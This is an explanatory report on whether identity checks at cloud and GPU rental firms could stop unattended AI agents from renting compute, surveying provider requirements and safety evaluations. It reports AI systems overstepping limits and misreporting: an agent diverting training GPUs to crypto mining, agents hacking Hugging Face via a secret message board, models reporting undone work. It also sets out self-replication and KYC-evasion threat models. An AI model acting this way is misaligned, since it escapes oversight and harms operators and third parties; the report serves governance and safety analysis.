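# Identity checks on cloud and GPU rental as a barrier to unattended AI agents

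## How does an AI agent rent a computer?

Identity checks on computer rental are how cloud companies and similar businesses find out who their customers are. Banks have long run these checks under the name "know your customer", or KYC, and researchers and the US government have proposed extending them to companies that sell computing power. One reason is the AI agent, a program built around an AI model that takes actions in several steps, such as opening accounts, running code and paying for things. An agent is unattended when no person watches or approves its actions, even if someone started it. Its operator is the person or organisation that set it running and that others could hold responsible for it.

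An unattended agent, meaning one with nobody in charge of it, needs a computer to run on, and the easiest way to get one is to rent it online. If every rental company checked its customers' identities, the agent might be unable to rent one. How likely that is depends first on how renting works and how much of it still needs a person.

### Who rents out computers

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the industry term for renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. The proposed US rule has its own legal definition. The part that matters most for AI is the GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs most AI models.

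The largest sellers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known as hyperscalers. Neoclouds are smaller companies that mainly rent out GPUs. One of them, Massed Compute, says in *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* that it owns its hardware and offers GPUs from $0.43 an hour, ready in about 90 seconds. A GPU marketplace owns little or no hardware and matches renters with GPUs belonging to many separate owners, called hosts. A permissionless network also matches renters with hosts, but it does so through shared software, usually a blockchain, that anyone can join without approval, so there is no company in between that could turn a renter away.

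### One rental from start to finish

An agent that rents a computer is already running on another one, perhaps its owner's laptop or an earlier rental. The rental steps are much the same at most suppliers, but sign-up requirements vary considerably.

| Step | What a person normally supplies | What software can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A sign-up and consent to the terms | The sign-up, where the provider accepts it from software |
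| Contact details | An email address, sometimes a phone number | Replies to messages, if the owner has given it the mailbox |
| Payment | A card, a bank account or cryptocurrency | Payment from funds the owner has set aside, or from its own wallet |
| Spending or GPU limit | A ceiling, or a request to the provider to raise one | Purchases below the ceiling |
| Access key | A few clicks on a settings page | Use of the key, and in some systems the request for it |
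| Loading the model | A choice of model | The download and installation |
| Running it | Supervision, or none | All of the work |
| Renewal | A saved card or a new deposit | Automatic payment while the money lasts |

According to Cloudflare (2026), a company whose network hosts and protects websites, an agent needs an account, a way to pay and an API token before it can put software online. An API token is a secret string that a program sends with each request to show that it may use the account. These requirements used to be the obstacle, but since April 2026 an agent can get all three from Cloudflare in one run. A person logs in to Stripe, a payments company, which vouches for their identity. Cloudflare then opens an account if the person's email address doesn't already have one. Stripe gives Cloudflare a payment token instead of the card number and by default limits the agent to spending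 $100 a month with each provider. The person still has to accept Cloudflare's terms, and to add a payment method if Stripe has none on file.

Cloudflare has invited any platform with signed-in users to take on the same role as Stripe, so Cloudflare's information about a new customer is only as good as the platform's. Banna reported in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that by June 2026 agents could set up services at 49 providers through Stripe, and account holders could set a separate cap for each.

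Cloudflare has also announced wallets for agents. A Chinese-language article from 凤凰网, *AI终于能自己花钱了，曾让半个互联网崩溃的公司，给Agent做了个支付宝* (2026), describes a main wallet controlled by the person and a second one for the agent. The agent can lose only what the second wallet holds, perhaps $10. When Cloudflare announced the wallets in August, customers could only reserve a name, and the payment functions were to come later.

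Users can also rent GPUs through an AI assistant. *Can't Afford an Expensive GPU?* (Pereira, 2026) describes a Higgsfield service that works inside ChatGPT and Claude. The user connects a Higgsfield account, specifies a machine and agrees to pay, and the machine starts. The assistant can then install software on it, but users who want the graphics program Unreal Engine must still open an account with its maker and arrange the licence themselves.

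Once a customer has an access key, renting a computer requires almost no human involvement, and the key works the same way for a person, a simple script or an agent. *API Hello World*, a tutorial from the GPU marketplace Vast.ai, starts with an account that has credit and a key the customer has created on a web page. A program then sends one request to search for a GPU by model and price, another to rent it, and a few more to check whether it is ready, which usually takes one to five minutes. The program connects, does its work and sends a last request to end the rental. The whole process costs between one and five cents. The sample search includes only hosts whose identity Vast.ai has checked, which protects the renter but does not identify the renter to the host.

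Vast.ai's home page, *Rent GPUs*, advertises that agents can use the service to "autonomously design, procure, and optimize their own compute", with deposits from $5. In the tutorial, which is more exact, the agent procures compute after someone has opened and funded the account.

Loading a model is also close to automatic. The same page offers ready-made templates for popular models, including Qwen3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters. This model takes up 54 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a single good gaming card. The strongest downloadable models are far bigger and need several expensive GPUs at once.

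That leaves renewal, where the question is money. At $0.43 an hour, a machine that never stops costs about $310 a month, and Stripe's default cap of $100 would keep it going for just under ten days. A saved card can pay such bills for as long as the card is valid, with nobody looking at them. Where customers pay in advance, the machine stops when the balance runs out. For an agent that has to earn its own keep, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the break-even condition as

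E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is expected revenue over some period and the costs are those of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed attempts. If the agent runs its own model on a rented GPU, the first and third costs are largely the same bill.

### Why the rental matters more when the model is downloadable

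Many agents run on a model that stays on its developer's servers. Each step the agent takes sends a request to that company, which can close the account and cut off the agent's access to the model, even if the rest of its software runs elsewhere. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A downloaded copy runs without the developer, who cannot recall it or switch it off. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models.

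A downloaded copy still needs a machine, and whoever controls the machine can stop it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rates cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible, because providers control both the hardware and the software that grants access to it, and they already cut off accounts routinely. This makes rental a possible control point, except when an operator owns suitable hardware. However, the paper focuses on the few customers able to train or deploy the most advanced models, and favors leaving individuals and small firms alone. An agent renting one GPU looks like one of those small customers.

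### Who, if anyone, is behind the agent

"An AI agent rented a server" can describe three quite different situations, and an identity check does a different job in each.

**The agent has an identified owner.** It rents in that owner's account and with the owner's permission. The Stripe and Higgsfield products assume this arrangement, and Qu and colleagues make it the lowest of their four levels of independence. At that level, a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and can shut the agent down by stopping the program or withdrawing its credentials. The agent may still be unattended, because its owner may be asleep or have lost interest in it.

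**The operator is hiding.** Someone set the agent running and does not want to be connected with it. Fagan (2026), in the law article *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, suggests escaping tax or liability for accidents as motives. Rental companies have long dealt with human customers who lie or send someone else. Here too, a person is available to handle whatever the sign-up demands, and investigators have a person to find.

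**No operator is left.** Fagan describes two ways an agent can end up without an operator by accident. An owner may lose custody of an agent that carries no identifying information, as one might lose a pet without a tag, or an agent may create another agent that carries no trace of its origin. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) adds the death of the owner, the loss of the cryptographic keys that control the agent, and the slow collapse of the online organisation that owned it. Neither work is evidence that such agents are common, since Fagan's argument is about what property law should do and *Agent Inheritance Protocol* is speculative design built around an imaginary technical standard from 2035.

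Hu and Fangting, writing about blockchains, point out that nothing marks the moment when an agent loses its operator. An ordinary cloud account behaves in much the same way for a while. If the operator dies or walks away, the key and the payment card still work, and the name on file is still the operator's. The operator would have passed an identity check at sign-up honestly. That check would matter again only if the provider repeated it or the agent had to open a new account elsewhere.

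Qu and colleagues' second level shows why that new account could be a serious hurdle. An agent at this level has enough money to cover its own costs but is still tied to a particular host or to an account that depends on someone's identity. Shutting down that one machine can stop the agent, however much money it has. At the third level, the agent can start copies of itself on new machines without help, and it persists if copies appear faster than others can take them down.

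### What a bank learns about its customers

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) traces KYC to the fight against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. In a bank it has four parts. The bank first identifies the customer by collecting a name, address, date of birth and usually an official number. If the customer is a company, the bank also asks about beneficial owners, the individuals who ultimately own or control it. Second, it verifies those details against documents or independent records. Third, it screens the names against sanctions lists and other lists of people it must refuse or treat with care. Fourth, it monitors the account while it is open, asks about odd-looking payments, and reports the suspicious ones to the authorities. Riskier customers get closer scrutiny, which Heim and colleagues note can extend to commissioning an intelligence report on a company's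 owners.

The first three parts carry over to computer rental fairly well. Providers already hold names, email addresses, card details and sometimes government identity documents, although Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this. Monitoring carries over less well. A bank can see who is paying whom, but a provider usually cannot inspect a customer's code or data, because it deliberately designs its systems to prevent this. It can see which hardware a customer has rented, for how long, and how much power it draws. It may be able to use this information to tell the training of a large model from the everyday use of one, but the information would look the same whether an agent's owner checks on it every hour or has forgotten it exists.

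### A name on file does not mean anyone is watching

A successful KYC check gives the provider someone to bill, warn, sue or name to the police. It doesn't show whether that customer is supervising the agent, and evidence from agents with known owners suggests that often they are not. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a case in which an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives a household example in which a person tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The shop can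 show that the order came through the customer's account, which identifies the customer but doesn't establish who approved the purchase. The company that provides the agent can show the instruction not to buy.

Some writers therefore want a second kind of check, on the agent itself. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls it "Know Your Agent" and divides it into five parts: who operates the agent and which legal person stands behind it; what the agent can do; which accounts and keys it holds, and with what limits; what evidence ties an action to someone's instruction; and who can pause the agent or undo what it did. Only the first resembles what a bank asks a new customer. The last comes closest to supervision, but a person who can stop an agent isn't necessarily watching it.

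Rules written for banks do not settle who should answer such questions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, points out that these rules assume a human account holder, and that it is unclear who the "customer" is when an agent controls the account and does the spending. If the agent has an identified owner, the sensible answer is the owner, even if the owner is asleep at the time. An operator who hides behind a false name or another person's name is also the real customer. If no operator is left, the provider may have accurate records of a customer who no longer exists. When such an agent does harm, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls the result an accountability gap. The provider can still switch the machine off if something prompts it to investigate.

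## What have AI agents managed when obtaining computing themselves?

AI agents can do most of the work of renting a computer, at least when a person has already supplied the account and the money. It is much less clear whether they could pass an identity check. The most direct test is *RepliBench*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in April 2025. Every model tested failed the identity check, but those models are now several generations old. Outside the laboratory, agents have also obtained computing without renting it or facing an identity check.

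### Signing up and passing a check

Early tests gave the agent an account that somebody else had opened. In 2024 OpenAI gave its model GPT-4o access to an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and asked it to load an open language model there and make it available to other programs. The task was one of a group about acquiring resources and escaping control. GPT-4o completed some steps but scored 0 percent over 100 trials. OpenAI, the agent's identified owner, had supplied the account, so the model had no identity check to pass.

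The AI Security Institute identified four abilities an agent would need to spread across the internet without help: obtaining a model's weights (its trained parameters), obtaining money or computing, copying itself onto new machines, and keeping its access to them. RepliBench measures these abilities with 20 families of tasks. The institute's summary gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

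Two of the families are directly relevant to renting computing. In one, the agent had to open an account with Amazon's cloud, including simulated email and text-message verification. In the other, it had to get fabricated identity pictures past a simple simulated KYC check. The institute treated these as separate problems. It mentions no identity document in its description of the cloud sign-up, and it presented the KYC task mainly as a measure of access to banks and other financial services. One therefore has to combine the two results to guess how a model would do at a cloud company that asks for documents.

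The institute ran seven leading models in a closed environment. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions counted. The measure was pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

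so a score of 50 percent needs a p of only about 0.067, or one success in fifteen attempts. This is generous for a sign-up, because a provider may well block a customer before the tenth failure. It is more realistic for work on the agent's own machine, where failed attempts cost little.

The models did best on tasks with a clear interface. They navigated providers' websites, chose machines of a suitable size and handled cryptocurrency payments. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, and the institute concluded that they would struggle to use the traditional financial system "without human enablers".

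The failure shows little about agents whose operators are hiding. The researchers were the identified owners of every agent they tested, but nobody was on hand to show a face or a document, so the exercise imitated an agent with no operator. An operator who is hiding can show both, or find someone else to do it.

The failure is not reliable evidence that the check would stop even an agent working entirely alone. Image generators had improved between the test and its publication, and the institute expected later models to do substantially better on the check. Some models also avoided tasks, either by reporting work they had not done or by noticing the simulation and refusing to continue, so a low score can come from refusal as well as lack of skill.

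The institute tested components of the process but never the whole, reasoning that a model that can't do every necessary step probably can't replicate. But passing an identity check is necessary only if every supplier the agent could use requires one. A model that fails the check but can do the other steps can still rent from a supplier that doesn't require one.

### Newer results

RepliBench scores rose quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. Across these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two closed models had passed 60 percent.

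| Ability | Best score | What it means for an agent that rents |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | 80% | Little, if the model is free to download |
| Obtaining computing | 84% | Covers dealing with providers and paying them |
| Copying itself onto machines | 46% | Matters once the agent has a machine |
| Keeping access to machines | 70% | Matters after that, for as long as it runs |

The table suggests that models had less trouble getting a computer than setting up a working copy of themselves on it. The four scores may come from different models. The 84 percent score doesn't show that models had learned to pass the identity check, because the institute lists that check among the skills it measures but gives no separate score for it.

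The AI Security Institute cautioned that its tasks were simplified, and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in a row undetected. It had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. Those judgements are now a year old. The same report put the best open models four to eight months behind the closed ones in general ability. If that gap has held, open models about as capable as those in the table have been available to download since the first half of 2026.

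More recent experiments have mostly not involved renting computing. The blog Live in the Future reports that AI agents' success rate at copying themselves to other machines rose from 6 percent to 81 percent in the year to May 2026, in tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The researchers had told the agents to replicate, and nobody reviewed the agents' commands. The target machines had known security weaknesses and suitable GPUs. The agents had known owners and didn't need to find a supplier, pay anyone or pass an identity check.

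The same blog says that Anthropic removed self-replication from its safety thresholds three months before that result, and that OpenAI no longer treats it as a trigger for extra precautions. If this is right, both companies have less reason to measure the ability and publish scores for it.

In Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could spread across cheap household electronics such as smart ovens and television boxes. GLM-5.2, from a family of open-weight models, completed the whole process in simplified tests, as did stronger models. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the researchers had removed some of the security steps.

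Household devices can hold only much smaller models, which were not yet good enough. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps but made mistakes combining them. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. They expected small models to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate. An agent running on household devices would spread slowly, doubling in number over days, and would have no rental account for anyone to check or close.

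### METR's case that identity checks would not be enough

None of these tests measures whether an agent could keep running for months while companies and police tried to stop it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that question in November 2024. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes describe a population of agents that grows outside anyone's control.

In METR's scenario, developers first lose control of a capable model because someone steals or leaks it, they release it openly, or it escapes. Copies of the model then earn money through crime or ordinary work and spend it on computing, which lets them run more copies. Finally, they avoid shutdown by spreading over many hidden groups of machines. To show that the copies could raise the money, METR calculated that a 5 percent share of an existing type of fraud, in which criminals impersonate business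 contacts by email, would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

METR found no decisive barrier to a population of AI agents reaching the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. It noted that agents could have more trouble obtaining GPUs because they aren't legal persons, but thought basic know-your-customer (KYC) checks would probably not be hard to get around. Agents could also turn to gaming GPUs sold in shops, which METR estimated made up about 10 percent of the computing available for running models.

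METR's argument rests on estimates and conversations with experts, and it assumes agents considerably more capable than those in RepliBench. The two can be reconciled, because RepliBench's models failed a check with no human help, while METR's agents have money and could pay for help. The gaming GPUs only partly undermine checks on rental, because an agent with no operator would still need to find someone willing to receive the cards, install them and pay for the electricity.

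METR's judgement also concerns basic checks, so it leaves open whether stricter checks, or checks that providers repeat during a rental, would slow the growth of the population of AI agents. Slower growth would still have some value, because each copy has to earn enough to pay for the next.

### An authorised agent that adds its own servers

Some companies want their agents to obtain computing, the opposite of METR's scenario. Javed's *Why Levangie Labs Chose Akash to Power the First Semi-Autonomous AI Organization* describes one of them, Levangie Labs, which sells AI agents to businesses and gets computing from Akash, a permissionless network. When one of its agents detects more work than its machines can handle, the agent gets additional computing through Akash's programming interface, then gives it up when demand falls. Akash says that no human is involved.

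The article is undated marketing from the supplier. It does not mention identity checks or say who opened and funded the account, how many machines the agents have added, how much they may spend or how often a person has had to step in. It describes something close to automatic scaling, which ordinary cloud customers have used for many years with simple rules and no AI. An agent may make better decisions about when to add a server, but in either case the company gives the permission.

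This agent has an identified owner, Levangie Labs, and probably runs unattended for much of the day. Levangie Labs would easily pass an identity check at sign-up.

### Agents that are meant to pay for themselves

Conway, a project by the developer Sigil Wen, is meant to work without that company account. Its agent template, the Automaton, monitors its own cryptocurrency wallet. According to Bankless' *Web 4 cost of autonomy*, the agent cuts its spending when the balance runs low and stops running at zero. The project also runs Conway Cloud, which sells servers and access to AI models for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value. Conway Cloud requires no account, registration by a person or KYC check.

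The Automaton's documentation says "No human operator required". The agent can make purchases without an operator, but someone has to fund it first, because under Conway's design an agent with an empty wallet doesn't run. That person may continue to supervise the agent, may be hiding, or may lose interest and leave it running. Because Conway Cloud has no registration, its records would not necessarily show which of these had happened.

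A person also supplies the computing. In an update to the documentation, the creator, who signs as Sigil, wrote that he had bought more physical servers for Conway Cloud. He has a name on file even if the agents do not. He could refuse them service, and if he keeps the machines in someone else's data centre, that company could refuse him.

It is uncertain how much of this has actually run. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarizes a February interview in which the founder claimed that thousands of agents were already operating, competing to make money on prediction markets and by selling software, and using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. The last claim is better evidence of spending than of earning. At the $0.43 an hour that Massed Compute charges for its cheapest GPU, $1,000 would last about 97 days. Agents that spend it in minutes are buying something much more expensive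 than one small machine, and they need either very high revenue or a patient backer.

The only detailed financial record is discouraging. *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, a post written in the name of an agent called samiopenlife, reports costs of $30 a day, mostly for running the model. Income covered about 2 percent of those costs. The agent published articles until two platforms banned or suspended its accounts, and it bid for jobs on a marketplace for agents, but every bid was rejected. All five of its sources of income failed within 40 days. Nobody has verified the post, and nothing in it links the agent to Conway.

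If the account is accurate, the agent fell far short of the break-even condition that Qu and colleagues set out, and it ran on somebody else's money. In the sense that matters most for rental, that person owned the agent, because they could stop paying for it. The agent had trouble keeping the accounts through which it hoped to earn money, but only its budget, not identity checks, limited how much computing it could buy.

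An agent can also pay for computing with donations. Autonomys' *An AI agent that manages its own compute and remembers itself* describes a "Funding Agent" that runs on a protected machine and holds its own wallet. Users send it money, and it automatically tops up its computing credits when they run low. The vendor says that the wallet's keys were created inside the protected machine and that no human can see them.

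This agent does not earn the money it runs on, but its makers would find it harder to cut off than an agent on a company card. They could presumably still shut down the machine. If they disappeared, however, the payments could continue for as long as users contributed, and the supplier would have no missed bill to investigate. Of these projects, it comes closest to an agent that could outlast its operator, though the vendor presents it as a demonstration and mentions no identity check at any point.

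### Computing obtained without renting

The clearest cases of agents acquiring computing against their owners' wishes involve no rental. One occurred while developers were training Alibaba's agent model ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' own paper, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

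The developers first suspected that a faulty setting or an outside intruder was causing the violations. When the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals, they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining cryptocurrency, and in another instance had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. It hadn't been prompted to do either, and its tasks didn't require them.

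The developers don't report the number of GPUs involved in the incident, the hours lost or any proceeds. They also report no sign that the agent meant to use the money, for instance to rent a server. They attribute the behaviour to side effects of training. They had a strong reason to look for an ordinary explanation, though, and the match between the two sets of records makes an outside intruder unlikely.

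ROME's developers were known and already had the right to use the GPUs, so the agent faced no identity check. Stricter identity rules would only have confirmed the developers' names. Monitoring exposed the mining, but the firewall showed only that something was wrong on those servers, and the developers needed their own logs to trace it to the agent.

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI went further: they used computing that belonged to strangers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know about this at the time. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later reviewed the events of July 7 to 13 at OpenAI's request and described how the agents had coordinated through a secret message board.

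Part of the activity ran on Modal, a cloud company. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a Modal customer had put a service online that let anyone on the internet run code on its machines (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said that the agent had used that service and that Modal's own systems had not been breached.

In this case, Modal's customer and the agent's operator, OpenAI, were different parties. Even a perfect identity check on the customer would not have stopped the agent from running its code. Investigators who started from the name on the account would have reached someone whose mistake was leaving a service open. Tracing the agent to OpenAI took other evidence.

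OpenAI has since used the incident to design a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measures whether a model respects limits, not whether it could rent a computer. It also concerns a model that stays under its developer's control, whereas users of open models can remove the safeguards quickly and cheaply, according to the AI Security Institute.

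## What do cloud companies and GPU marketplaces ask of a renter?

Cloud companies and GPU marketplaces mostly ask for a working email address and a payment method, and some also ask for a phone number. They tend to ask for an identity document only in particular cases, such as when an order looks suspicious. A customer who pays and behaves normally may never face the kind of check that every model failed in RepliBench.

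### Amazon, Microsoft and Google

In 2025, a new customer of Amazon's cloud supplied an email address, a postal address, a payment card and a phone number, which Amazon confirmed by text message or call. Microsoft also asked for a phone number and a card, and Google asked for a card. Amazon and Google could also ask for documents if the payment or the account looked wrong. These requirements may have changed since.

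Opening an account was not enough to rent a GPU. The hyperscalers set quotas, which cap how much of each type of machine an account can use. Amazon's standard quota for its main types of GPU machine was zero, so a new customer had to request an increase. Amazon could approve small increases automatically but sent larger ones to its staff. Google gave new customers $300 in free credit, but they could not use GPUs or request a higher quota until they switched to a paid account. Microsoft gave $200 in credit and also refused quota increases to free-trial accounts.

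A quota belongs to an account, so an agent working in its owner's established account can use whatever quota the owner already has. An agent that opens a new account starts with little or none, and may have to explain to one of the provider's employees why it needs the machines.

### Smaller cloud companies

Some smaller companies let customers choose between proving who they are and paying in advance. Latitude.sh, which rents whole physical servers, first places a temporary $5 hold on a new customer's card. The customer then either uploads a government identity document through Stripe or buys $100 of credit. After that, accounts on hourly plans start with a spending limit of $100. The company says the procedure is meant to keep the platform secure and "avoid abuse".

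Latitude.sh accepts either $100 in advance or a passport, which suggests that it wants protection against unpaid bills more than it wants to identify every customer. The advance payment covers the first $100 of a customer's bill, and a passport makes a customer who doesn't pay easier to pursue.

Vultr, a general cloud company that also rents out GPUs, relies on limits on the number of machines an account can run and their total cost, which it sets to control "costs or excessive usage" (Vultr, 2025). To request a higher limit, customers confirm their profile, give the size of their organisation, describe what they use the account for and type their name as a signature. The signature makes the customer responsible for the answers but does not verify them. Vultr accepts cards, PayPal, Alipay, UnionPay and cryptocurrency.

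Database Mart, a hosting company, may have a person review a new account before any service starts. It says these reviews usually take two to four business hours, and that it asks for further identity documents in special cases. Customers under review may be unable to order or upgrade services, but their existing services usually keep running. A review would therefore delay an agent seeking its first server there, but would probably not interrupt an agent that already has one.

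Several companies also say in their contracts who is responsible for an account. San Francisco Compute's *Terms of Service* (2024) require accurate registration details, forbid impersonation, and hold customers responsible for everything done under their password. The company may suspend an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. It says it has since set up a marketplace where each listing gives the price, start time, rental length, region, and number and type of machines.

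CUDO Compute, another marketplace, accepts only adults and legal entities that can enter into binding contracts. An agent is neither, so the customer has to be a person or organisation behind it. CUDO Compute reserves the right to require verification for access, but it may not verify everyone. At TensorDock, anyone who signs up on behalf of a company has to promise that they have the authority to do so. Such clauses help a provider that later wants to close an account or recover a debt, but they would not stop an agent at sign-up unless the provider checked the promise.

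### Vast.ai

Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement* names Vast.ai Inc., with a Los Angeles address, as the party that contracts with customers. The company runs the accounts, payments, search and rental software, while hosts set the prices and maintain the hardware. Vast.ai reports in *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue* that it serves more than 120,000 developers, researchers and businesses and has hundreds of hosts.

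Vast.ai requires renters to verify an email address before they can rent anything. They pay in advance, by card through Stripe or in cryptocurrency through BitPay or Crypto.com. Vast.ai also limits how fast a new account can spend. This limit is close to zero until the customer verifies the email address, then rises automatically over time, and large customers can ask for a higher one. The sign-up instructions for ordinary renters do not mention an identity document.

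According to its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Vast.ai may collect a customer's name, address, phone number and date of birth. Customers can decline to give these details but may lose access to some features. The company records IP addresses, compares accounts to find people who use several identities, and keeps some information after a customer leaves. It may give personal information to the police or a court.

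This information could help an investigator, but much of it is only what the customer typed in. The card may be better evidence of identity, because a bank has normally checked the cardholder. Vast.ai tells customers that it never sees their card numbers, which go directly to Stripe. An investigator might therefore need records from Vast.ai, Stripe and the bank to trace a rented machine to a person.

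Vast.ai's instructions for hosts are inconsistent about identity checks. *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue* tells hosts to complete identity verification when they sign up, but the company's technical guide mentions only a separate account and a hosting agreement. Both documents are undated, so it is unclear whether every small host goes through an identity check.

Hosts also have to receive money, which usually means revealing more personal information than spending it does. Vast.ai pays them through Stripe, PayPal or Wise. Stripe keeps on file the name, address and taxpayer number of each host paid through it, and American hosts paid through Wise give Vast.ai a tax form.

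The strictest requirements apply to hosts that want Vast.ai to list them as data centres. They need a registered business, a recognised security certificate for the building, proof linking the business to the building, and normally at least five servers. The owners provide government identity documents. In *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, Vast.ai says it also keeps records of who owns these businesses and where their money comes from. Vast.ai asks these suppliers for roughly what a bank asks of a company, mainly to reassure customers with sensitive data.

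The label "verified" in Vast.ai's search results describes the machine rather than its owner. Software assigns the label after testing the machine's reliability, network connection and performance, and removes it when the machine develops a fault. A search limited to verified machines, like the sample search in Vast.ai's tutorial, therefore does not select hosts whose identity Vast.ai has checked.

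Renters and hosts learn little about each other. *Vast.ai*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that Vast.ai shows renters the host's country but not the host's name. The reviewers' first test machine was in Czechia, and they had to guess its owner from its internet address. Hosts have no established way to message the customer using their machine. Only Vast.ai deals with both sides, so it is the natural party to check the identity of either.

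Vast.ai stops a customer's machines when their balance runs out, but keeps their data and continues to charge for storage until they delete the machines. Customers can avoid the interruption by letting Vast.ai charge their card whenever the balance falls below an amount they choose.

It is less clear when Vast.ai would stop a customer who still has money in the account. The *Privacy Policy* mentions enforcing the terms of use and acting against fraud, which implies some power to close accounts, but does not list the grounds.

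A Vast.ai host physically controls its machine but has promised to leave it running. The price and end date are fixed once a customer rents the machine. If a host lists a machine until June 30 and changes its mind in February, it can refuse new customers but must serve existing ones until June 30. It could switch the machine off anyway, but that would break the contract and lower its reliability score. A host that suspected nobody was in charge of a rental would do better to report it to Vast.ai.

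### io.net

io.net looks more like a permissionless network, because it has its own cryptocurrency and its hardware belongs to many separate hosts. In practice, a company runs the service. Its *Privacy Policy* names io.net, inc. as the business that collects and uses customers' data.

ownyourmind, an anonymous site that rates such projects, describes io.net as a centralised GPU marketplace with a system of token payments. It reports that the company's own servers assign jobs, set up groups of machines and check the hosts' hardware. An anonymous rating is weak evidence, but io.net's notices to hosts point the same way. Some hosts use an older type of login credential that expires after 365 days. When it does, their machines can no longer log in to io.net and they stop getting work. On a network with no gatekeeper, no company would issue such a credential.

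io.net uses its blockchain mostly for payments. It pays hosts in its own token, IO, even when the customer has paid in something else. Hosts must also stake tokens (lock them up as a deposit) before they can receive block rewards, the extra tokens the network pays for keeping machines available. Neither the payments nor the staking determines who may rent a GPU. Akash, where software matches renters with hosts, works differently.

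Renters on io.net can pay by card, with a $10 minimum, or in USDC, a dollar stablecoin. They can also pay in IO at a discount of 5 to 10 percent, though io.net says 95 percent of users pay mainly in dollars or USDC. Businesses that spend at least $5,000 a month can arrange to be invoiced and pay by bank transfer. Under a 2024 version of its *Privacy Policy*, io.net may collect a name, postal address, email address, phone number and job title. It is unclear which of these a new renter must provide, or whether io.net checks any of them against a document.

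On October 1, 2025, io.net stopped letting customers order bare metal (a whole physical machine) by themselves, so they now have to write to its sales team. They can still order virtual machines, which are software-defined shares of a physical machine, themselves. io.net did not present the change as an identity measure, but a customer who has to negotiate with a salesperson is likely to face more questions than one who fills in a form.

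io.net's requirements for hosts mostly concern their equipment. A home computer needs at least 12 gigabytes of memory, a suitable processor or graphics card, and a reasonably fast internet connection. A new device can take work only after a 12-hour wait. Hosts add a cryptocurrency wallet to receive their earnings. It is unclear whether they must also show an identity document.

io.net can presumably stop a rental, since its servers set up and manage the machines. The host can also switch off its own computer.

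### The requirements side by side

The entries for Amazon, Google and Microsoft describe 2025. "Not established" means that the requirement is unknown, not that the company has none.

| Supplier and date | Renter's identity | Host's identity | Payment | Limits on new accounts | Who can shut a workload down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (2025) | Email, address, phone, card; documents if something looks wrong | Amazon runs the machines | Mainly card | GPU quota of zero until Amazon raises it | Amazon |
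| Google (2025) | Google account, card; documents if something looks wrong | Google runs the machines | Mainly card | No GPUs during the free trial | Google |
| Microsoft (2025) | Microsoft account, phone, card; documents not established | Microsoft runs the machines | Mainly card | No quota increases during the free trial | Microsoft |
| Latitude.sh (undated) | Card, then a government document or $100 of credit | Latitude.sh runs the machines | Card, cryptocurrency | $100 on hourly plans | Latitude.sh |
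| Vultr (limits September 2025; payment undated) | Profile; use and signature for higher limits; documents not established | Vultr runs the machines | Card, PayPal, Alipay, UnionPay, cryptocurrency | Caps on number and cost of machines | Vultr |
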